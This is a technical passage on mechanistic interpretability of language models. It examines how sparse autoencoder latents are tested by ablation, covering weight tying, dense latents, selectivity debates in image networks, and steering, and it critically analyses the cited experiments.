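The simplest case is a latent that fires on a word fragment. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2's tokenizer splits "despair" into "des" and "pair". A latent that fires on "pair" might respond to the fragment or to the whole word "despair", which the model can recognise only once it reaches the last fragment. Testing the latent on "a pair of shoes" would distinguish the two. Lindsey and colleagues saw a model combine fragments this way in their French example, where the pieces of "contraire" together activated multilingual units for opposites.

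Punctuation can carry information about the text around it. Bricken and colleagues found a DNA latent that fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT", a standard way to begin a DNA sequence. Strictly, this is a false activation, because the punctuation is not DNA. But switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed, so the activation was useful.

#### Planning a rhyme at a line break

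Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on only one token in this poem, the newline (line break) after the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units at the newline and added a unit for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. Suppressing the "rabbit" units also changed words earlier in the line so that they led to a different ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the unit for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

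The "green" unit came from a different poem, where it had the same planning role. It also fires on the word "green", including misspellings, in many other contexts. Since newlines in rhyming poems are rare in ordinary text, a histogram of the unit's activations there would probably suggest a word detector with a few stray activations on line breaks. A researcher who dismissed those activations as noise would miss the unit's role in planning the rhyme.

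The result may not apply to every poem or model. Lindsey and colleagues found units for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a way of completing couplets that involves little planning. Near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first, where "end of line" units mark the place to find the rhyme. These units help the model rhyme without representing a planned word.

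*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from the model's activations. Probes at the newline did better than probes at the first word of the new line, and the gap grew with model size in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. This suggests larger models have more information about the rhyme at the line break, although a probe can't show that the model uses it.

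A latent that fires on newlines in poems could therefore represent the line break, the end of a line of verse, or a planned word such as "rabbit". The "bank" test works here too, with the newline in place of "bank". If the latent represents line breaks in general, it should also fire in prose and code. If it represents the end of a line of verse, it should fire in poems whatever the rhyme. If it represents "rabbit", it should stop firing when the researcher changes "grab it" to an ending that doesn't rhyme with "rabbit".

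## Removing a single-token latent to see whether the model relies on it

Test sentences can show what a latent responds to, but researchers have to change the model's activations to find out whether the model relies on it. Cho and colleagues removed about 23,000 single-token latents, one at a time, and measured the model's score for each latent's token. In most layers the score fell more than it did for comparison latents. However, the typical fall was tiny and may partly result from how they selected the latents.

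### One removal, step by step

Zero-ablation subtracts a latent's contribution at a position where the latent is active. The effect on the output is the resulting change in each logit:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad \Delta_t = z_t(x') - z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of a target token $t$, and a negative $\Delta_t$ means that the removal lowered it.

Suppose a model has two dimensions instead of thousands, with $x = (3, 1)$, and the latent has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the latent subtracts $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ from $x$, which leaves $(1.8, -0.6)$. If this happens after the last layer and the unembedding vector for "follow" is $(1, 0.5)$, the logit of "follow" drops from 3.5 to 1.5, ignoring the final normalisation. The drop of 2 is the activation times the dot product of the decoder vector and the unembedding vector.

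If a rival token has the unembedding vector $(0, 1.25)$, its logit also falls by 2, from 1.25 to −0.75, so the odds between the two tokens stay the same. A token's logit can therefore drop without the token becoming less likely.

If the latent is in an earlier layer, later layers also process the changed vector, so the final effect can be larger or smaller than this direct effect, or have the opposite sign. The subtraction leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model can still use the same information if other latents carry it.

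### The experiment

Cho and colleagues tested the latents that their decoder-vector method had selected. Each latent's target token is the one whose embedding is closest to the latent's decoder vector. They ran each model on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, about 524,000 tokens in all, and averaged $\Delta_t$ over the positions where the latent was active. They left out latents with fewer than five such positions.

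They compared each single-token latent with several randomly chosen latents from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two. For each layer, they used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether removing the single-token latents tended to lower the logit more than removing these controls. With 208 layers to test, about ten would pass at the 5% level by chance if there were no effect. They therefore applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

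The logit fell significantly further for single-token latents in 178 of the 208 layers. Of the other 30 layers, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. Another was the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which had only one latent to test.

The controls are weaker than they look, because Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token latent fires. According to Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the standard Gemma Scope SAEs are those with closest to 100 active latents per position. With 16,384 latents in the dictionary, a random one would be active at a given position only about 0.6% of the time. If the procedure subtracts what the control contributes there, it usually subtracts nothing, and the test mostly compares removing an active latent with removing nothing. The median change for controls on Gemma-2-2B, −0.00006, fits this explanation.

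### How much one latent matters

If the other logits stay the same, a change of $\Delta$ in a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta}$. A change of −0.1 lowers the odds by about 10%. On Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median change was −0.0024, which lowers the odds by about 0.24%. A layer with a hundred latents can pass a significance test even when most individual effects are this small.

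The effect also varies by type of token. Cho and colleagues pooled 26,594 latents from six models and counted those whose removal moved the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction:

| Type of token | Latents | Mean change in logit | Moved by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
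| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

Content nouns make up more than half of the sample, and removing the latent had almost no effect on this measure for 87% of them. In a separate check of Llama Scope, 69.7% of 2,872 latents moved the logit by more than 0.1. These figures can both be right because Llama-3.1-8B is unusual, with a median change of −0.37, while no other full-depth set of SAEs had a median beyond −0.03.

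The Llama latents would be only 11% of the pooled sample. In the five categories above, about 15% of latents pass the threshold. If that rate holds for the whole sample, roughly 4,000 latents pass, and the 2,000 from Llama are half of them. The combined rate for the other models would then be about 8%.

Part of the gap between models may come from how they calculate logits. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes a function that squeezes the final logits between −30 and 30. At an uncapped logit of 20, it shrinks a small change by about a third, far too little to explain a 150-fold difference in medians. The SAE family doesn't explain it either, since the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, also with Llama Scope SAEs, had a median of only −0.0031.

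### Early and late layers

On Gemma-2-2B, the effect grows with depth. With the Gemma Scope SAEs, the mean change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. With a set of BatchTopK SAEs on the same model, the corresponding changes were −0.006 and −0.182. One would expect this in a transformer, because few layers can alter a late latent's contribution before it reaches the unembedding.

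Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow this pattern. Its mean change was −0.006 in layer 0 and −1.83 in layer 1, the largest of any layer. From layer 2 to layer 29 it varied between about −0.3 and −1.0, with no upward trend.

Cho and colleagues also measured how much each removal disturbed the logit lens in later layers. With BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, removals in the first quarter of the layers caused 16 times as much total disturbance as removals in the last quarter. With Gemma Scope, they caused about seven times as much. They conclude that early latents affect the output through effects that spread through the network, while late latents affect it directly.

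But an early layer has more layers after it. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have 22.5 later layers on average and the last six have 2.5, a ratio of nine. If the totals are sums over later layers, early removals disturb each later layer slightly less than late removals do with Gemma Scope, and almost twice as much with BatchTopK. Most of the difference in the totals may therefore come from counting more layers.

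### What the score measures

If a latent fires on "follow" and its target token is also "follow", the experiment measures the model's score for another "follow" immediately afterwards. Writers rarely repeat a word like this, so lowering that score might not affect the model's predictions, or might even improve them. Cho and colleagues call the effect "necessity", but the experiment doesn't identify anything the model needs the latent for. A latent for "Barack" could be essential for predicting "Obama" and still have little effect on the score for a second "Barack".

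Digits are an exception because they often repeat. The Gemma Team reports that Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 2005 contains two "0" tokens in a row. This may be one reason digits had the largest effects.

Removing the apostrophe latent was more informative in this respect, because the largest drop was for "s", a sensible next token.

Selecting latents by their decoder vectors can also pick out latents that predict a token instead of responding to it. For example, a latent in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has the target token "al", but Neuronpedia describes it as "the word et". It probably fires on "et" and promotes "al", as in "et al." The score for "al" measures a useful prediction, but the latent doesn't detect "al", so it would be misleading to call it a single-token latent in the same sense as the "follow" latent. If such latents are more common near the output, they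 could also partly explain why the effect grows with depth.

### Shared embeddings make a drop more likely

Like GPT-2, some other models use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, an arrangement known as weight tying.

Suppose a latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the embedding $e_t$ of its target token. In a tied model, $e_t$ is also the token's unembedding vector, so removing the latent has a direct effect of

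$$-f_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert\,c$$

on the token's logit, again ignoring normalisation. The activation and both lengths are positive, and Cho and colleagues selected only latents with $c$ above 0.2. The direct effect of removing one of these latents is therefore always negative. Later layers can offset it, but the selection makes a drop likely before the experiment begins.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied models and Llama 3 as untied. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 are both tied, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as tied too. The DeepSeek-R1 model uses the Llama 3.1 architecture, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, so it is probably untied. Even in a tied model, the embedding and unembedding can differ slightly, because a popular research library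 adjusts the unembedding when it loads the weights (*Towards Interpreting Language Models*, 2024).

In untied models, the direct effect should be close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in one untied model and −0.001 in another. They did not report this comparison for Llama. If its vectors are equally unrelated, a latent's alignment with a token's input embedding would give no reason to expect that removing the latent directly lowers the token's output score.

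Weight tying can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in the untied models. It was significant in 59 of the 64 layers of Llama and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 119 of the 144 Gemma layers. In Llama, removing the latent presumably changes what later layers compute, so a drop there is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a drop of the same size in Gemma.

#### The alignment-matched control

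Cho and colleagues tested whether alignment with the embedding explains the effect. For each single-token latent, they looked for other latents in the same SAE whose cosine similarity to the target token's embedding was within 0.02 of its own. Few such latents exist, so when they found fewer than five, they used the five closest. The typical mismatch in cosine similarity was 0.18 for Gemma Scope and 0.51 for Llama Scope.

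They ran this test in five layers of Gemma-2-2B and four of Llama-3.1-8B. In eight of the nine, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean change was −0.475 for single-token latents and −0.035 for controls. But in layer 1 of Llama, the mean changes were −1.91 and −1.32, so the controls had about 70% as large an effect, even though they were much less aligned with the embedding and did not count as single-token.

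The closest matches are all on Gemma-2-2B, where 315 controls within the 0.02 limit had a median change of +0.00004, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token latents. This seems to rule out alignment as the cause, but it is strange in a tied model, where a latent with the same alignment and a similar activation should have a similar direct effect. Alignment also had almost no correlation with the drop in the logit across all the Gemma controls in this test. The simplest explanation is that most of the controls were barely active at the positions tested, so there was little to remove.

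The test therefore shows that having a decoder vector near a token's embedding isn't enough for a latent to produce the effect. It doesn't show whether subtracting any vector with that alignment, at the same strength and in the same places, would lower the logit just as much. A researcher could test this without searching the dictionary for matches. Let $\hat{e}$ be the token's embedding scaled to length 1 and $r$ a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it. The vector

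$$c\,\hat{e} + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;r$$

has exactly the required cosine similarity. Scaling it to the length of $f_i\,d_i$ and subtracting it wherever the latent fires would match the alignment, strength and position all at once. If the latent's removal still had a larger effect, alignment alone could not explain it.

### Anchoring and recovery

Cho and colleagues use two further measures to compare SAE families. A layer *anchors* a later layer if removing its single-token latents changes the target token's standing in the later layer's logit lens significantly more than removing controls does. *Recovery* is the share of latents whose target token, after the latent is removed, stays within twice its original rank in the same layer's logit lens, with some leeway for tokens near the top. Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as redundancy, meaning that other latents make up for the missing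 one.

| Model | SAEs | Median change in logit | Layers that anchor a later layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
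| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

They conclude from the last two columns that the model relies on the latents in Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, while those in Llama Scope are locally redundant. The median changes contradict this for Llama-3.1-8B. Its latents have the highest recovery, but removing them lowers the final logit far more than in any other model. If other latents compensated for the missing ones, the final logit should hardly change.

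The name "recovery" is also misleading, because the measurement happens in the same layer as the removal, before any later layer could compensate. A high value means only that the removal didn't move the token far down the ranking at that point.

Weight tying could also explain the contrast. Both models with Llama Scope SAEs appear to be untied, while all the models with Gemma Scope or BatchTopK SAEs are tied. Because the logit lens uses the unembedding, removing a vector that resembles a token's input embedding may hardly affect that token in the logit lens if the model is untied, whatever the SAE family. Anchoring has the same problem because it also relies on the logit lens.

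The cut-off for recovery makes this worse. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, so a token that starts at rank 70,000 can't fall to more than twice that rank, and its latent always counts as recovered. In an untied model, the current token could easily start that low in the logit lens of an early layer. In a tied model, it is more likely to start near the top, where a fall from rank 10 to rank 25 counts as a failure to recover.

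Cho and colleagues argue that the difference between families is not an artefact of the method, because their random controls recover almost 100% of the time in every model. But those controls weren't chosen for their similarity to the target token's embedding, so they can't reveal a problem that affects only latents resembling that embedding.

### Different SAEs on the same model

Comparing SAEs on the same model avoids the problem of weight tying. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B where a Gemma Scope SAE and a BatchTopK SAE had a single-token latent for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent shifted the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent, and disturbed later layers nearly twice as much. The recovery rates were almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

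BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, so latents compete, whereas the JumpReLU function in Gemma Scope determines separately whether each latent is active. To test whether competition concentrates a token's information in a single latent, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs, whose latents also compete, with JumpReLU SAEs of equal width. All were from another developer and for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Across 142 matched tokens, removing a TopK latent shifted the rank by 200 places and removing a JumpReLU latent shifted it by 311, the opposite of what we would expect if competition had this effect.

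They infer that the activation function alone can't explain the differences between families, which leaves the rest of the training recipe as the likely cause. But the reversal depends on measuring ranks. In the layer 1 SAEs, the mean logit change from removing a TopK latent ranged from −0.152 with 25 active latents per position to −0.036 with 100. For JumpReLU it was about −0.04 at every sparsity level. By this measure, removing a TopK latent had the larger effect in three of the four settings. These averages include latents without a match, so the samples differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

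The SAEs in the comparison of 627 pairs also differ in much more than their activation function. The BatchTopK SAEs appear to be those described in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which have 32,768 latents and were trained on 750 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Matryoshka training requires small subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Neuronpedia's *6-res-matryoshka-dc* page suggests that about 40 latents are active per position, compared with about 100 in the standard Gemma Scope SAEs, which are half as wide.

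The Gemma Scope SAEs also differ in how they were trained. Those for Gemma 3 come from a separate release, described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they were trained with a form of the Matryoshka objective and a penalty on latents that fire very often. This might be why Gemma-3-1B, with 91% recovery, differs so much from the other Gemma models with Gemma Scope SAEs.

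Clearer evidence that the recipe matters comes from layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, where Cho and colleagues compared two JumpReLU SAEs from different developers. Removing a latent multiplied the token's rank number by about 1.4 in the Gemma Scope SAE and about 4.2 in the other. They suggest that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder vectors reduce the disturbance. Length alone can't do this, because ablation subtracts the product $f_i\,d_i$, and halving the decoder vector while doubling the activation leaves that product unchanged. After training Llama Scope, He and colleagues rescaled its latents in this way. Fixing the length during training might still lead the SAE to a different solution.

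### The model's function or the SAE's division of labour

In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the Gemma Scope latent for "al" lowers the logit of "al" by 0.38, while removing its BatchTopK counterpart lowers it by 2.72. The model is the same in both cases, but the two SAEs assign different amounts of its activation to the "al" latent.

Suppose an activation contains three units of a direction that promotes "al". One SAE might assign all three to a single latent, while another divides them equally among three latents that fire together. Removing one latent then takes away three units in the first SAE and one in the second. Someone with only the second SAE might conclude that the model hardly relies on the latent, although the model relies on the direction equally in both cases.

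The size of an ablation effect therefore depends on both the model and the SAE. A large effect shows that subtracting this vector at these positions changes the model's output, but a small effect may only mean that the SAE split the information among several latents. Claims about function are safer when several SAEs recover the same direction and ablating it has similar effects in each.

SAEs agree quite well for some kinds of token. Cho and colleagues compared Gemma Scope with BatchTopK on 474 matched pairs in Gemma-2-2B and counted how many later layers each latent anchored. The counts differed by no more than two layers for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, such as "operatorname", but for only 29% of function words. This is a reason to be more cautious about a latent for "the" than about one for a rare piece of code.

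### Compensation in later layers

Even if an SAE puts everything about a token into one latent, other parts of the model may compensate when that latent is removed, masking the effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads and on ordinary text, although the repair is noisy and incomplete.

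Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present before any removal. They studied how four models classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed that signal in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. When the signal weakens, the opposition weakens too, which looks like repair.

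A component like this would make a latent seem less important than it is. If a latent raises a token's logit by 1.0 and a later component cancels 0.8 of that, removing the latent lowers the logit by only 0.2. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying the signal in steps instead of deleting it, which shows whether the response is proportional or starts suddenly at some point. Their results concern neurons and similar components, but the method would work equally well for an SAE latent.

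### Evidence for a specialised function

To show that a latent has a specialised function, a researcher has to specify that function before removing the latent. For a "Barack" latent, it might be predicting "Obama" as the next word. The researcher would first measure how much removing the latent worsens this prediction, compared with removing other latents that are active with similar strength on the same occurrences of "Barack".

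The researcher would then check other tasks that depend on the same word, such as choosing "he" in the next sentence or recalling that the person was a president. If removing the latent harms all of these equally, the latent carries general information about "Barack" and has no special connection with "Obama". The tasks should include less obvious ones such as spelling, where the "short" latent turned out to matter.

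Finally, the researcher would look for substitutes by removing the latent together with others that fire on "Barack" or have similar decoder vectors. If removing either of two latents lowers the logit of "Obama" by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 2, each could replace the other. The researcher would then attribute the function to the pair, and the small effect of removing one latent would be a poor measure of how much the model depends on the information they share.

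## Whether narrow latents matter more than broad ones

A model does not necessarily rely more on a latent that responds to one word than on one that responds to a fifth of all tokens, even though the narrower latent seems to have a clearer job. Before SAEs were in common use, researchers disagreed about a similar question in image classifiers, partly because they used different readouts (the quantities they measured after changing the network).

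### The dispute over image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. A unit here is a single neuron or a feature map, which is the output of one filter across the whole image. They scored each unit with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

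Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit active for only one class.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activity to zero and measured the loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the resulting increase in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, though they tested only selectivity for classes, not for simpler visual features.

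Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed single units, but measured accuracy on each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

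The small overall drop and the large class drops are compatible. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute only

$$\frac{23 + 15}{365} \approx 0.10$$

percentage points to it.

The bed unit was one of many such cases. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of this network, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of the 365 drops will usually be above zero even for a unit with no special role, because some predictions change by chance. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than removing units did.

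Across all the units, removing the more selective ones did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class each unit affected most. Selectivity also gave some indication of which class that would be. A simple classifier that received each unit's selectivity for every class identified the worst-affected class 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

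#### Training networks to be less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested whether networks need selective units in the first place by adding a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded the average selectivity index. They changed the training because removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective units.

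ResNet18, trained normally on small photographs, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity until the mean fell to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a mean of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the normal network. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to about a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at a strong setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

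These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who tested whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether a network has to learn such units. A network that learns without selective units recognises bedrooms another way, but AlexNet may still rely on its bed unit once it has been trained.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. The penalty made these less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity barely changed. Those layers still had selective directions, even though their units were less selective. An SAE latent corresponds to a direction rather than a unit, so an SAE might still find those directions. The results for single units therefore can't settle whether selective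 latents matter.

Selectivity affects other measures differently. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data). It also cites follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors) but less robust to naturalistic changes to the images.

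### Latents that fire very often

If narrowness were a sign of function, the latents that fire most often would be the least likely to have a function. Many researchers have suspected that these *dense* latents are a by-product of SAE training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined them mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, counting a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Their percentages imply that a little over 100 of the 16,384 latents at layer 25 are dense.

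#### The retraining test

Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE cover from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents, which is evidence that training does not produce them regardless of the data. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the SAE trained on the remainder still had many dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

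This is good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the residual stream. It doesn't show that the model uses those directions, since an SAE can faithfully describe activations even in a network that has learned nothing.

The geometry of the latents helps explain why they fire so often. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the opposite direction. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be above or below its usual value. If the model tracks such a quantity at every position, at least one of the two may be active much of the time. For example, Sun and colleagues found dense latents whose directions track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text.

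#### Regulating uncertainty

The best evidence of a function concerns the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain its next-token prediction is. Output entropy is different from token entropy.

Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding maps them to nearly zero. They can still affect the prediction through normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a standard length before the unembedding. A large component in one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the other components are smaller after rescaling.

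Suppose the part of a vector that affects the logits has length 3, and a part at right angles to it, which the unembedding ignores, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so after normalisation the part that affects the logits is 3/5 of the total length. If the ignored part is removed before normalisation, the remaining part is the whole vector, and every logit is multiplied by 5/3. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 2, the difference grows to 3.33. The same token remains more likely, but its probability rises from 88% to 97%, and the entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.22 bits.

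At layer 25, about 0.4% of latents have encoder vectors that lie substantially in the ten directions with the least effect on the logits. Three-quarters of these latents are dense, and those make up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE. The logit lens is of little use for them because it mostly lists tokens that the model rarely saw in training.

Sun and colleagues tested these latents by fixing the residual stream's component along each latent's decoder vector at a constant value and measuring the change in output entropy over 10,000 tokens of text. Some of the latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the signal carried by this latent and its opposite partner lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation's scaling at its original value, as the explanation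 above predicts.

The random latents are a weak control, because they probably account for much less of the vector's length. Removing any large component that the unembedding ignores would make the model more confident. However, the combined activation of latent 14325 and its partner also correlates strongly with output entropy in ordinary text, and removing some latents of the same type had almost no effect. These results make it plausible that the pair helps regulate uncertainty.

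Sun and colleagues identified several other types of dense latent, but these types account for less than half of all dense latents. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Frequent firing therefore doesn't indicate whether a latent has a function.

### What activates a latent and what it changes

Another type of dense latent shows why counting activating tokens can mislead. Latent 15287 at layer 25 is very broad, firing on 16% of tokens, but 98 of the 100 next tokens whose logits it affects most in one direction begin with the letter R. Layer 25 has 21 dense latents of this kind, which respond to many tokens but have fairly narrow effects.

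A latent's encoder and decoder can involve different tokens, and different numbers of them. The table compares this latent with three others.

| Latent | What activates it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe latent 556 in Pythia | Mostly apostrophes | Mainly the logit of "s" |
| "The" in mathematical writing | Mostly one word, in one kind of text | Logits of many mathematical terms |
| Latent 15287 in Gemma-2-2B | 16% of all tokens | Logits of tokens that begin with R |
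| Latent 14325 in Gemma-2-2B | More than 10% of all tokens | Confidence in the prediction as a whole |

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate both roles from the weights alone, without running any text. Let $r_i$ be a latent's encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector. For each token $t$, with embedding $e_t$ and unembedding vector $u_t$, they calculate

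$$\text{input score} = r_i \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output score} = u_t \cdot d_i,$$

after applying the model's final normalisation to $d_i$. A high input score means that the token's embedding tends to activate the latent. A high output score means that the latent tends to promote the token.

Liu and Deng call a latent *semantic* if its ten top-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. A latent whose top tokens are "http", "HTTP" and "https" would fit well. "Semantic" here is therefore closer to "token-specific" than to "meaningful", and a latent for a theme expressed in many different words could easily fail the test.

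Averaged over layers, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B are semantic by their output scores. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. For Gemma-2-2B, the share ranges from 10% with the strictest settings to 50% with the most lenient. The pattern across layers is much more stable. In both models, the share is high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the output.

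In Llama-3.1-8B, many early latents are semantic by their input scores, but the share falls to almost nothing after the first third of the layers. The share that is semantic by output scores is close to zero in early layers and exceeds 50% in the last one. Early latents therefore seem to specialise in recognising tokens, and late ones in predicting them. This separation can't be seen clearly in the Gemma models because weight tying and the close alignment of their SAEs' encoder and decoder vectors make the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

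#### Do latents with narrow outputs matter more?

Liu and Deng also removed semantic latents, choosing 100 in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. Where possible, they paired each one with a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.02 to 0.13 for the same logit when they removed its partner.

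This readout favours the semantic latent, because the latent paired with it has no link to the same token. It is like comparing the bed unit with a window unit in AlexNet by removing each and measuring only the accuracy on bedrooms. Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, which is a fairer comparison, and the semantic latents still had much larger effects.

The experiment matches each semantic latent with a partner by the length of the decoder vector, not by activation, so the removals can differ greatly in size. The researchers tested each semantic latent at the peak of its strongest example, while its partner only had to be active there. In Gemma Scope, every decoder vector has length 1, so matching on length has no effect. The experiment shows that semantic latents have large effects when they fire at their strongest, but it can't show that a narrow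 output makes a latent more important.

#### Effects on attention

A latent can also matter by influencing attention, even if it doesn't promote any recognisable group of tokens. Attention layers determine where to move information from by comparing a *query* at one position with *keys* at that position and earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices to estimate how much the latent would influence this process. In most layers of the Gemma models, non-semantic latents had more influence than semantic ones. In Llama's early layers, semantic latents could have more, perhaps because later layers have to move information about the words just read.

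The logit lens would not show this role. A researcher who removed such a latent and looked only at the next token might miss it too, because the effect could appear several words later.

### Choosing latents for steering

Steering uses a latent's decoder vector, so we expect a latent's effect on the output to be a better guide to its usefulness for steering than the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed selecting latents by an *output score*, which measures their causal effect on the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this method, proposed another, and compared steering performance with how well people or models can describe latents.

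The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score was a language model's accuracy at using descriptions of latents to predict which passages activate them. For steering, they added decoder vectors while the model answered instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

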